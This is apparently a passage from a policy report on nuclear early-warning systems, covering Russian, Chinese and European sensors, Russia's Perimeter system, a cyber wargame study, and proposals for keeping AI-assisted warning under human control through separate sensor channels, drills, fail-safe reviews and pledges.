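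Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. At the time, the White House was considering whether to let Ukraine use American weapons against targets inside Russia, and it soon allowed their use against units attacking from across the border. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), the introduction to a collection of essays, concludes that the use of new military technology in the war has not contributed to nuclear escalation so far.

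The attacks show that a nuclear power can suffer damage to a warning radar during a war without responding with nuclear weapons. But two attacks are too few to show how likely escalation is. Even if each had carried a 50 percent chance of a nuclear response, there would have been a one in four chance of seeing none. The conditions were also fairly favorable to restraint, since the attacker had no nuclear weapons, the drones caused limited damage, and Russia had other ways to judge whether a nuclear attack was coming. A US strike on several radars and satellites at once would test Russia's restraint much more severely.

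### A wargame about cyberattacks

Wargames are one way to study decisions that leaders have never had to make. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) uses one game, played by 580 people in 115 teams at universities, military colleges and other places in several countries. Most players were American, and many had worked in the military, government or universities.

Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbor. In the first scenario, the neighbor stirred up an uprising and claimed a border region. In the second, it invaded and prepared its nuclear forces. The researchers told each team whether it had a cyberattack that could stop the neighbor from launching its nuclear weapons, and whether the neighbor had one that could do the same to the team. They assigned these capabilities at random. Both attacks had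 "a high probability of success", but nobody knew how long they would last.

| What the team had | Nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used its cyberattack, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack and a vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| A cyberattack only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| A vulnerability only | 28% | None provided | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | None provided | 0% |

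No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, only teams that had a cyberattack available did. Many players with only a vulnerability said it made them more cautious, because they doubted their own weapons would work. By contrast, having a cyberattack encouraged teams to plan air strikes and other operations against the neighbor's nuclear forces, apparently because they trusted it more than its description justified. About 30 percent of the teams without a cyberattack still included one in their plans for the second scenario.

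Vulnerability also led some teams to give lower-level commanders authority to launch, or to plan to automate retaliation. These measures could preserve a second strike if communications failed, but they make an accidental or unauthorized launch more likely.

Some of these percentages represent small numbers of teams. Nuclear use in 9 percent of second-scenario games means at most about ten teams used nuclear weapons. If the four groups were about the same size, roughly six of those teams had only a cyberattack and three also had a vulnerability. That difference could easily be due to chance, as could the differences in alerts. Chance would less easily explain why every team that used nuclear weapons had a cyberattack.

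The game also simplified the problem by matching the two countries evenly and having no opponent react to a team's moves. The researchers deliberately made the cyberattacks more powerful than real ones are likely to be. The players were not national leaders, and no lives depended on their choices.

More importantly for entanglement, the game was about losing the ability to launch, and the teams knew what the cyberattack was for. Acton is concerned about an attack of unclear purpose on a shared sensor. The results are evidence against the idea that fear of a vulnerability usually leads to a nuclear first strike, but they don't show how leaders would react to losing a warning satellite during a war.

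### Would sharing deter an attack?

An enemy that fears nuclear escalation might leave a shared satellite alone. The United States has tried to encourage this fear. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the main public statement of its nuclear policy, it threatened to consider using nuclear weapons in response to attacks on command and warning systems. Acton calls the threat disproportionate and thinks adversaries might dismiss it as bluster.

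China may benefit from the same effect. Acton and colleagues suggest that it might resist separating its nuclear and conventional missiles because the mixture helps deter US attacks on the conventional ones. By contrast, the Russian contributors to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Entanglement* (2017) attribute their country's mixing of nuclear and conventional forces to cost and administrative convenience.

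The evidence suggests that such deterrence is unreliable once fighting is serious. Armavir's nuclear role did not stop Ukraine from attacking it. In the first scenario of Schneider and colleagues' game, teams that were themselves vulnerable used their cyberattack about half as often as other teams. In the second scenario, this restraint disappeared.

### How much damage could the system take?

Acton (2019) writes that the United States reduced the number of backups in its nuclear command system after the Cold War to save money. *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review* (Acton 2018) notes that losing even one of the six planned warning satellites could interrupt continuous coverage.

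How much damage the system could tolerate depends on what leaders want it to do. Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* argues that several nuclear states have adopted more demanding plans, so less damage would push them to escalate. Damage limitation is especially demanding because it requires finding and tracking an enemy's mobile weapons. Launch under attack can tolerate little loss of satellite coverage because radar alone would detect the missiles too late.

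Retaliation by submarines doesn't depend on early warning, so it could survive much heavier losses, but the order to launch still has to get through. Acton considers command aircraft the least vulnerable means of communication now, though long-range hypersonic interceptors might threaten them in future. A government confident in this kind of retaliation could lose several warning satellites without having to decide quickly what the attack meant. For the same reason, Acton expects the risk to fall if the United States and Russia rely less on launch under attack.

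Larger constellations should help as well, because an owner who can spare a few satellites has less reason to panic after losing one. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) similarly argues that a network with many small parts and several routes between them can lose a lot of them before it fails, while one that depends on a few large hubs can fail after a few attacks.

But she expects different designs to carry different risks. She thinks a conventional attack is most likely to cause unintended nuclear escalation where nuclear and conventional systems share a few hubs. A shared network with many small parts is harder to disable but more complex, so her main concern there is accidents. Separate nuclear networks with many parts would be the most resilient to cyberattack, but also the most expensive and least efficient.

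The low-orbit network combines two of these designs. It has hundreds of satellites but only two planned operations centers on the ground, both running the same software. An enemy might find the centers a more attractive target than the satellites. Both centers are in the United States, so a missile strike on them would be much harder to present as part of a distant conventional war.

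## Are Russia, China and other nuclear states taking the same path?

China is following the American path more closely than Russia is. It is building missile silos, warning satellites and radars at the same time, and US officials think it wants to be able to launch before an attack lands. Russia also has a large warning system but depends less on satellites and puts more effort into communications that could survive an attack. Smaller nuclear states mostly do without early warning or get it from the United States.

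### Russia's radars and satellites

Russia relies mainly on ground-based radars for early warning. *Early warning*, a Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces page by the independent researcher Pavel Podvig, lists 15 operational radars in 2026, at ten sites in Russia and one in Belarus. Eleven are modern Voronezh models. The true total may be lower. In an August 2026 update (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2026), Podvig wrote that it was unclear whether the two radars at Armavir had resumed work after Ukraine's 2024 drone attack, or whether an old radar at Olenegorsk, in the far northwest, still operated.

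Russia needed many of the new radars because the breakup of the Soviet Union left several older ones in other countries. This need had little to do with American weapons. Russia stopped using the radars in Ukraine in 2008, Azerbaijan in 2012 and Kazakhstan in 2020, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Blog archive*. New radars on Russian soil gradually filled the gaps.

The satellites have been less dependable. According to Hendrickx's *EKS*, Russia announced a new family of satellites, called EKS, in 1999 and signed the main contract in 2002, but didn't launch the first one until November 2015. The Moscow Times reported that the old satellites could at one stage watch for US launches for only three hours a day, and that by February 2015 none of them worked.

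Russia has since launched six EKS satellites into highly elliptical orbits. Podvig believes four could watch all the likely launch areas continuously, but that reliable detection would probably require all ten planned satellites.

Outsiders can't tell how many of the satellites work now. On December 28, 2025, Podvig wrote in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2025) that only one might still be working, because the others had stopped making the regular orbit corrections he expected. Four days later, he conceded in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026) that he may have been too hasty. The older satellites had to hold precise positions because they looked for missiles against dark space, an arrangement that contributed to the 1983 false alarm. The new ones can apparently look straight down at the Earth, so they can drift more. Other observers had noticed that four satellites began shifting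 west around September 2025 and that their radio signals still looked normal, which suggests a planned maneuver.

A country that counted on satellites to launch under attack would have found it very hard to accept nine months without any. Podvig argues that Russia relies on them less than the United States does because of a decision about strategy. In a 2019 post for Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, he writes that after a fierce internal dispute in the late 1960s and early 1970s, the Soviet Union chose to plan mainly for riding out an attack and then retaliating.

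Not everyone agrees that this is still Russia's policy. Global Zero's *A Closer Look At Russia's Nuclear Doctrine* interprets a published statement of doctrine as confirming a launch-on-warning posture. In 2022, President Putin said that Russia would launch hundreds of missiles when its warning system reported an attack (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024, *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*). But a leader has good reason to make this threat in public, whatever the country's actual plans are. Russia could keep the option of a quick launch, as the United States does, while designing its forces to work without it. The long gaps in satellite coverage fit that explanation better than they fit heavy reliance on a quick launch.

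### What Perimeter does

Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, has a reputation as a machine that could start a nuclear war by itself. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, describes it more narrowly as one of several ways to deliver a launch order, within a larger command system that works roughly like this:

1. The early-warning system detects an attack, and the leadership issues a "preliminary command". This launches nothing, but it allows the command system to transmit a launch order.
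2. Reserve command posts wait for that order.
3. If they lose contact with the leadership and have confirmed an attack, for example by detecting nuclear explosions on Russian territory, they can issue the order themselves.
4. Perimeter's command missiles fly over the country and broadcast the order.
5. Surviving missiles in silos launch automatically, without any action by their crews.

Warning serves a different purpose in this Russian system than in US launch under attack. It must arrive in time for the leadership to unlock the system, and the explosions can then confirm the attack. A false alarm alone would not cause a launch by this route. The tradeoff is that Russia depends on bunkers, radio links and explosion sensors that must work after a nuclear attack.

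The main dispute is whether the third step still needs a person. A Soviet memorandum criticized officials for paying too little attention to a proposal for automatic operation, which shows that the system didn't work that way at the time. Viktor Khalin, a retired general who helped develop Perimeter, has since written that Russia can retaliate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. Once leaders had switched on the automatic mode, a launch would need no further human decision.

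In *Could a machine give Russia’s nuclear launch order?*, Khodorkovsky (2026) calls the difference between an officer turning a key on seeing a red light and a wire connecting the light to the key enormous, because an officer can hesitate and check again. Podvig thinks this difference matters little. He worries more about automation at the first step, where people assess the warning and issue the preliminary command.

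Podvig's argument is persuasive if leaders issue that command only after detecting an attack. Under the Soviet proposal, however, they would have switched the system to automatic mode when a crisis began, before any warning. An officer in the bunker would then have been the last person able to notice that a communications failure had coincided with a faulty sensor. People do sometimes resist an order that looks wrong. Podvig recounts that when the Soviet missile forces' command center once sent a preliminary command by mistake, only one missile division raised its readiness, because the others recognized the error.

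Khalin's statement is evidence of what the equipment can do, but it doesn't show that Russia operates it in automatic mode. Reports in September 2026 that Russia had revived the Dead Hand also overstated the evidence. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) used procurement records to document a large upgrade of a command bunker inside a mountain in the Urals between 2018 and 2024, including more than 600 km of electric cable. The records are strong evidence of construction, but Podvig points out that Russia never deactivated the bunker, which is only one of Russia's reserve command posts.

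### China's move toward launching after warning

China has pledged since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. For decades it planned to absorb an attack and retaliate later with a small force. Hors d'Oeuvres of Battle (2024), a blog that follows the Chinese military, notes that China's long-range missiles had serious survivability problems before the current buildup.

The claim that China now wants to launch after a warning comes mainly from US assessments. The US Department of Defense (2025), in its annual report to Congress on China's military, calls the capability "early warning counterstrike", which is essentially launch under attack. The Pentagon thinks China "probably made progress" toward this in 2024 and will keep practicing it for the rest of the decade, according to California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*.

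Such a launch would not openly contradict China's pledge, because the enemy would have fired first. But if the warning were false, China would have started a nuclear war while believing it was keeping its pledge.

China's new silos are the strongest physical evidence that it is taking the same path. War on the Rocks counts 320 of them in three fields, built for solid-fuel missiles that need no fueling before launch. According to Breaking Defense (2025), the Pentagon judges that China has probably loaded more than 100 of the silos and that the missiles are "very likely intended to support" early warning counterstrike. The silos give China the same reason to launch quickly that the Minuteman silos give the United States.

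The silos could also be useful without a quick launch. If an attacker couldn't tell full silos from empty ones and aimed two warheads at each, it would need 640 warheads to attack all 320. This would use up much of the attacker's force even if China waited until after the attack to retaliate. The silos alone therefore don't show what China intends, but the warning satellites make the Pentagon's interpretation more likely.

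China probably launched two more early-warning satellites into geosynchronous orbit in 2024 and early 2025. The satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, with an alert reaching a command center within three to four minutes, according to Pentagon figures repeated by the Heritage Foundation. The Pentagon also says China has large ground radars that can probably detect missiles thousands of kilometers away, which would give it two physically different kinds of sensor.

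These Chinese times are close to the American ones in Blair's schedule, but they only cover the period until an alert reaches a command center. They leave out the time needed to judge whether the attack is real, and for leaders to confer and send an order. About 26 minutes would remain for these steps if a missile took 30 minutes to arrive, and about 11 if a submarine fired one that took 15 minutes.

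If China adopts this posture, it will need its infrared satellites for the same reason the United States needs SBIRS, and a small number in geosynchronous orbit would be just as exposed. China may already be looking for a remedy, since the Pentagon expects China's planned low-orbit communications constellations, which will have thousands of satellites, to help with early warning too.

### Allies and smaller nuclear states

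Britain and France keep nuclear-armed submarines at sea, so they don't need warning within minutes to be able to retaliate. Britain hosts one of the large US-built warning radars and receives American satellite data. France launched two experimental warning satellites in 2009, but according to United24 Media they never led to an operational system. According to analysts at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, as summarized by Euromaidan Press (2026), the United States is effectively Europe's only source of early warning of Russian missile launches.

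On October 15, 2025, the French and German defense ministers signed an agreement to implement a satellite-based missile warning system called Odin's Eye (Reuters, *Germany, France sign deal for satellite-based early warning system*, 2025). They also signed a letter of intent for JEWEL (Joint Early Warning for a European Lookout), which would combine the satellites with a ground network (European Spaceflight, *France and Germany Agree to Implement ODIN'S EYE Missile Warning System*). Each country will probably launch one or two geosynchronous satellites, according to GovExec (2025).

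France and Germany have committed to having the space-based early warning system by 2030, Robert Wall reports in *France, Germany See Space-Based Early Warning System In 2030*. That is ambitious, since the current development phase was due to last until late 2026. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *JEWEL* presents the project as a way for Europe to have its own warning and to contribute to NATO's missile defense. Germany has no nuclear weapons, and the ministry's account does not connect JEWEL with launching French ones. The motive here is partly dependence on an ally, as well as the threat from an adversary's missiles.

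India and Pakistan have too little time for the American approach. Over short distances, a ballistic missile on its most efficient path flies for roughly

√(2 × range / g) seconds, with the range in meters and g = 9.8 m/s²

New Delhi and Islamabad are about 690 km apart, so a missile would take a little over six minutes to fly between them. Six minutes into Blair's schedule, staff would still be trying to reach the president. Neither country is publicly known to have warning satellites, and satellites could not give them enough time for a considered launch under attack. Hiding and dispersing missiles before a war would help much more.

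North Korea has chosen a more dangerous substitute for early warning. A law it adopted in 2022 calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system.

### How rivals drive each other's demand for warning

When one state buys defenses, it can create a warning problem for another. For example, the missile interceptors that the United States has deployed to protect large areas work only above about 100 km. Fetter and Sankaran think this is probably the main reason Russia and China are developing long-range nuclear gliders, which fly at 40 to 50 km.

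Those gliders in turn reduce the warning time US radars provide. Fetter and Sankaran calculated the effect for an attack from the Russian missile base at Dombarovsky on the US silos around Minot, North Dakota. The flight path passes almost directly over the US radar in Greenland, so this is the most favorable case for the defender.

| | Ballistic warhead | Glider |
|---|---|---|
| Radar detection | Baseline | 9 minutes later |
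| Arrival | Baseline | 3 minutes earlier |
| Time between radar detection and the last moment for a launch decision | 14 minutes | 2 minutes |

Two minutes would barely be enough to tell the president that radar had confirmed the attack. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that the United States might stop requiring radar confirmation and accept two infrared observations, one of the rocket's launch and one of the hot glider. Launch under attack would then depend on satellites that can track gliders. The change would also weaken dual phenomenology, since both observations would be infrared.

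The problem becomes serious only if Russia or China deploys the hundreds of gliders needed to threaten most of the 400 US silos. Fetter and Sankaran also see a benefit in gliders, because a state that is confident its weapons can get past missile defenses has less reason to build more of them or to launch early.

Precision weapons may have a similar effect on command bunkers. *Russia Has Modernized the Perimeter Retaliatory Nuclear Strike System* (Esina, 2026), a Russian newspaper report, quotes the American analyst Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks the work in the Urals reflects Russian concern about growing US capabilities. A Norwegian expert in the same report mentions that the US used bunker-busting bombs in Iran. Those attacks began in 2025, so they can't explain purchases made from 2018 to 2024, although a general fear of such weapons could.

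### Can new sensors find mobile missiles and submarines?

This feedback depends on whether better sensors threaten a country's ability to launch a second strike. Fetter and Sankaran break the task of destroying a mobile missile into four steps, each of them difficult. The attacker has to see the launcher, recognize it, track it and hit it before it moves.

Ordinary satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, and over land they have both about 30 percent of the time. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of hourly weather at two US submarine bases and two bomber bases. All four were visible at once for only 64 of 8,760 hours.

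Radar works at night and through cloud, but covering large areas has been very expensive. In 2007, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that keeping an area in view 75 percent of the time at a resolution of one meter would take 88 satellites, with each additional satellite costing about $1 billion. Companies now build small radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million. Each can survey only about a hundredth as much ground as a satellite in the 2007 study, so matching one would take about 100 of them, at a total cost of $500 million to $1 billion. By this rough measure, the cost of watching the same area has fallen by about half at best. The bigger advantage of a large constellation is that another satellite soon passes overhead.

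Software then has to recognize the launcher. The Soviet Union once worked on a mobile missile that would travel in what looked like an ordinary truck, among hundreds of thousands of real ones. A defender can also use camouflage and decoy radio transmitters. The defender may not reveal these tricks in peacetime, so an attacker could hardly be confident that its software would work in a war.

An attacker that found a launcher would still have to hit it. US long-range nuclear missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive and can't receive new target information in flight, so the launcher could move before they land. The attacker could instead bombard everywhere the launcher could have gone. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this would take up to a dozen warheads if the launcher had to stay on one road, and at least several dozen if it could use other roads or drive across country. At 36 warheads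 each, destroying 100 launchers would take 3,600, almost the entire US stockpile of about 3,700.

Submarines are even safer from satellite radar. A submarine moving fast near the surface can raise waves of 10 to 20 cm, which radar might detect if the operator already knew where to look, but one moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 meters makes no detectable surface waves.

Fetter and Sankaran accept that satellites might see submarines preparing to leave port or mobile missiles preparing to leave their garrisons, and that an enemy expecting war might then strike before they left. That risk would give the observed state a reason to want earlier warning. It could also keep more of its forces dispersed all the time, which would protect them without requiring a quick decision.

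Many of the same technologies help the defender. Large low-orbit constellations can carry orders, detect launches and provide navigation signals that are harder to jam. They would also be hard for an enemy to destroy. With 30,000 communications satellites in orbit, about two dozen would be high above the horizon anywhere on Earth. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that a capable state should be able to counter constant surveillance with concealment and deception. They are less sure that governments will trust those measures without also building more weapons. A government can't fully test its concealment against a rival's secret sensors, so it may want faster warning out of fear, even where those sensors can't find what it has hidden.

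### What the five recognized nuclear states say about AI

The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, the five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, all want AI to help them detect threats early and understand events better. They also all stress human oversight of nuclear decisions, according to *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023), a European Leadership Network study. The table combines the study's account of their military AI aims with their main public statements on nuclear weapons through 2024.

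| State | Aim for military AI | Statement on nuclear decisions |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Technological superiority | 2022: a human will remain "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions |
| Britain | Technological superiority | 2022: human political control of nuclear weapons at all times |
| France | Strategic autonomy | 2022: human control, in a joint paper with Britain and the United States |
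| China | "Intelligentized" warfare, with AI at every level | 2024: human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, in a joint statement with the United States |
| Russia | Global standing and sovereignty | No comparable formal pledge |

These pledges differ in scope. The American pledge mentions the information that reaches the president, so it extends to at least some warning software. The Chinese pledge concerns the decision to use the weapons, so a government could honor it even if software alone judged whether an attack was under way. Saltini also found it unclear how closely the five states agree on what keeping humans "in the loop" means.

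There is much less evidence about what these states have fielded. Saltini commissioned literature surveys on China, France, Russia and Britain, and spoke confidentially with experts from those four countries and the United States. She found that older, rule-based AI was already part of nuclear command systems, but she found little public information about AI in nuclear systems outside the United States.

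More recent accounts contain only hints of the use of AI in nuclear command. The Pentagon reports that China is investing in automated detection and tracking from low-orbit satellites and is almost certainly working on AI for wargames, but neither amounts to such use. Khalin's "automatic" mode only has to check whether a fixed set of conditions is met, which a simple circuit could do without machine learning.

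## Can states limit this dependence and still get timely warning?

States can limit their dependence on new technology and still get timely warning if they only need to know that a large attack is under way. Infrared satellites and ground radars provided that warning before anyone added machine learning or hundreds of low-orbit satellites. Limiting dependence is much harder if warning systems must also track a glider to its target or guide an interceptor.

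The remedies apply at different stages as dependence grows, from the first demand for faster information to the loss of older equipment and skills. Apart from the UN votes, the opposition listed here is a judgment based on each group's interests.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost | Likely opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal hardened system | Leaves a way to warn if newer equipment fails | Duplicate equipment | Officials who want one joint network |
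| Independent sensor channels | Stops one fault from reaching every display | Separate software and staff | Programs that save money by sharing parts |
| AI that can't hide data | Lets crews see what the software rejected | More data to send and check | Developers of fully automated systems |
| Drills without the new technology | Preserves older skills | Crew time | Commanders short of staff |
| Staged testing | Delays reliance until there is evidence | Slower delivery | Agencies that put speed first |
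| Fail-safe reviews | Finds dependence that managers have missed | Outsiders' access to secrets | The organizations under review |
| Human-control pledges | Rules out a launch by machine alone | Less freedom to automate | Six nuclear states voted against the UN version |
| No-attack pledges | Gives enemies a reason to spare warning systems | Loss of useful wartime targets | Military planners |
| Giving up prompt launch | Reduces the demand for warning within minutes | Possible loss of silo-based missiles | Supporters of those missiles |

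### A small system that works alone

A minimal hardened system would do very little and share nothing essential with the larger network. A few infrared satellites would send their data directly to protected ground stations, at least one of them mobile. Simple software that engineers rarely changed would show how many launches the satellites had detected, where the missiles came from and roughly where they were heading. The station crews would report to the assessing commander by voice, and an equally simple link would carry the president's order to the forces.

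A state could limit its dependence by keeping a minimal, hardened warning system. The Pentagon's "thin line" of survivable communications already provides part of such a system, which would also need survivable sensors. *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (Higgins, 2025) recommends that warning systems still function if AI fails or becomes unavailable. The minimal system would also have to work without the low-orbit satellites, their laser links and the joint command network.

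It could detect the rocket that launches a glider, but it couldn't follow the glider closely enough to predict its target. It would also be hard to keep small, because people who saw that it was reliable would ask to connect other systems to it, as they did with earlier warning equipment, and each connection would add software. In most years it would look like an expensive duplicate of a better system.

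### Channels that stay separate

Independent channels must be designed so that no single part can change everything the commander sees. Satellite reports would pass through one set of computers and communication lines to one display, and radar reports through a separate set to another. Fusion software could still combine the reports on a third display, but crews could always check the other two.

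Engineers could test the rule by asking, for each part, which displays would change if that part produced false data. NORAD's faulty chip of 1980 couldn't alter the data that satellites sent directly to the command posts. Some shared parts are easy to overlook. For example, two channels with different software might take their time signal from the same GPS receiver or receive updates from the same server.

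Higgins also suggests using several AI programs trained on different data, so that one bad dataset doesn't mislead all of them. This would help with ordinary errors such as wrongly labeled tracks, but less in a nuclear attack, because no dataset contains a real attack and every program might fail in the same way.

### AI that can't hide a report

Software that sorts tracks could rank them, label them and show how it reached each result without deleting the originals. This is fairly easy on the ground but harder in the low-orbit network, where software on the satellite might discard a dim glider as clutter and leave crews with nothing to check. Keeping the originals there would mean sending or storing many weak detections, which would use capacity that the designers wanted to save.

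No one could look at all the raw data. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could overwhelm decision-makers with information in a crisis. The raw data should therefore go to the crews, while the president mainly needs to know which kinds of sensor agree.

Crews could check a random sample of the tracks the software rejects. This would be good protection against an error that repeats across many tracks, but almost none against a single mistake. Suppose crews check one rejected track in 50. If the software wrongly rejects one missile, the chance that its track is in the sample is only 2 percent. If it wrongly rejects 100 missiles in a large attack, the chance that at least one is in the sample is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent.

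US Strategic Command appears to be moving toward greater reliance on AI. Its commander said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). That mission covers much more than missile warning, so the statement doesn't establish that warning crews need AI.

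### Drills and staged tests

A drill could show whether crews can still give timely warning without a new technology. Crews would face a simulated attack with the track-sorting software switched off, and then another with the laser relays unavailable. Observers would time each step from the first detection to the commander's assessment. If the crews were too slow, planners would know that timely warning depended on the missing technology and could either protect it or bring back an older method. The drills should run on separate equipment, because in 1979 simulated data reached NORAD's live displays.

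Drills also reveal backups that have failed unnoticed. Suppose a backup develops a hidden fault every 1,000 days on average, only a drill reveals it, and technicians then fix it at once. The backup would be out of order about 16 percent of the time with one drill a year, and about 1.5 percent of the time with one a month.

Staged testing controls how fast crews come to rely on new software. At first the software would process live data without showing crews the results, and engineers would compare its answers with the crews' own. In the next stage, crews would see its advice only after making their own judgment, which should reduce automation bias. The old system would stay in service until the new one had met written targets, including in simulated attacks where other equipment was failing.

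Frequent updates undermine this kind of testing. A perfect record over a year's 6,000 or so launches would support an error rate below one in 2,000. If developers retrained the program every three months, each version would face only about 1,500 launches, and a perfect record would support only a rate below one in 500. Combining the records would require showing that the versions are nearly the same, which is hard to do with neural networks.

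Delay also means crews must keep using worse equipment. The case for delay is strongest when it comes to retiring the old system, because that step is the hardest to reverse.

### Independent fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a regular, independent check on how well a country guards against using nuclear weapons by accident, by mistake or without authority. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), Isabelle Williams calls for every nuclear-armed country to conduct reviews that take AI into account.

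Williams argues that keeping a human in the loop is necessary but not sufficient. A person may make the final decision but base it on an AI's assessment. AI may also speed up events so much that people need it to keep up. And AI used outside the launch process, in intelligence analysis or cyber operations, can influence that process, and a rule about launch decisions doesn't cover those uses.

This argument is convincing for missile warning, because a president can't personally check a missile track. Williams's evidence that AI is already entering nuclear operations is weaker, because her examples come from conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran.

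The United States has done this kind of review before. In 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney set up a commission under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN, to look for ways that an accident or a disobedient crew could lead to nuclear use. It finished in 1992, and its work contributed to the later decision to put coded locks on submarine missiles. In the defense law for fiscal 2022, Congress required a new review of nuclear weapons and their command and warning systems. The investigations of NORAD in 1980 and 1981 were similar, but they began only after false alarms had exposed the problem.

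According to Williams, earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, but both assumptions may fail with AI. A modern review would need to trace a false report from each sensor to the president and find every point where software could change it without anyone noticing. A review done every ten years would go out of date as engineers replaced the software, so major updates would need their own smaller reviews.

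Reviews are cheap compared with satellites. A government can also start one without a rival's agreement and keep the results secret. But reviewers can only recommend changes, which the organizations that run the equipment may ignore.

### What the pledges and UN votes cover

On November 16, 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the two countries' first joint statement of this kind. It contains no definitions and no way to check compliance.

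Suppose warning software mistakes clutter for 200 missiles and reports them with 99 percent confidence, and a president orders a launch in response. Both countries could still say they had kept to the statement, because a person made the decision. Governments are thinking about this kind of integration. The European Leadership Network (2025) writes that the five recognized nuclear states are considering AI for functions that might affect nuclear decisions directly or indirectly.

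Later texts go further, as this comparison shows.

| Text | What people must control | AI that shapes a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Not covered |
| UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Probably covered, though the text doesn't name early warning |
| US report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, May 2026 | Informing the president's decisions and carrying them out | Covered, with no standard for how carefully a person must check |
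| Declaration by members of the nuclear ban treaty, December 2026 | Nuclear weapons | Named as a risk, but no nuclear state belongs to the treaty |

The American wording comes from the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. An operator who approved a false track after a two-second glance might satisfy that wording. A narrower US law for fiscal 2025 protects the principle of human action only in carrying out the president's decisions. Russia said in 2026 that human judgment plays a decisive role in its nuclear affairs, and India said that nuclear decisions will remain under human control. The association finds no agreed definitions and no active talks among the major nuclear states on putting the principle into practice.

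Resolution 80/23 was the General Assembly's first attempt to deal with AI in nuclear command. Mexico was among the sponsors, according to NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025). The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies saying these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The preamble comes closest to the problem of false warning when it raises concerns about misleading AI outputs and shorter response times. General Assembly resolutions like this one are not legally binding.

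Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) reports that the Assembly's disarmament committee approved the text by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly then adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. No nuclear state voted in favor, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), and China, India and Pakistan abstained. The resolution cites a joint statement by China and the United States, but neither country voted for it.

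In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered for Britain and the United States as well, the three governments objected that the resolution didn't sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits. They have a point about the text, which mentions benefits only for disarmament, such as verification, and none for warning. But nothing in it forbids AI in warning systems, and the three governments repeated their own pledge to keep humans involved in "informing" nuclear decisions. Their stated objection doesn't explain why they couldn't accept the resolution's main demand. (A US complaint about a "global governance regime" concerned a separate resolution on military AI in general.)

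The ban treaty's members explicitly mentioned early warning on December 4, 2026. WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that the 75 countries called on nuclear states to ensure human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

Governments could make a more useful pledge about the warning data, such as promising that crews will always be able to compare an AI-produced warning with the original sensor reports. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly argues that agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Rivals couldn't inspect each other's software to verify this, but a state that kept the promise would be safer from its own false alarms even if its rivals didn't keep theirs.

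Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that agreements on AI can remain relevant for years, even though AI changes quickly, because militaries absorb new technology slowly. Many AI testing standards are also commercial and partly public, so governments could refer to them without revealing secret programs.

### Promising not to attack warning systems

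According to APLN, Marina Favaro's 2021 study proposed that nuclear states commit not to target each other's nuclear command, control and communications. If governments trusted this promise, they would have less reason to interpret a failed satellite as the start of an attack, or to buy so many spares.

The main military objection is that entanglement makes these systems valuable targets in a conventional war. Plans to limit damage in a nuclear war may also depend on disrupting the enemy's command system. A narrower promise, covering only the few large warning satellites in high orbits, would restrict military planners less and be easier to monitor than a ban on cyber intrusions. But it would become less useful as warning moved to low-orbit satellites that also support conventional operations.

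A promise among nuclear states not to attack early warning systems, even if they all kept it, would not have protected the Russian radar at Armavir from Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons and would not have been a party. It also would not prevent false warnings that start inside a system.

### Giving up prompt launch

Under the remedies discussed so far, leaders may still need to decide within minutes. A government could instead remove launch under attack from its war plans and rely on forces that can survive an attack, mainly submarines at sea. It would still want early warning to protect its bombers and the president, but radar confirmation in the eighteenth minute would no longer come too late.

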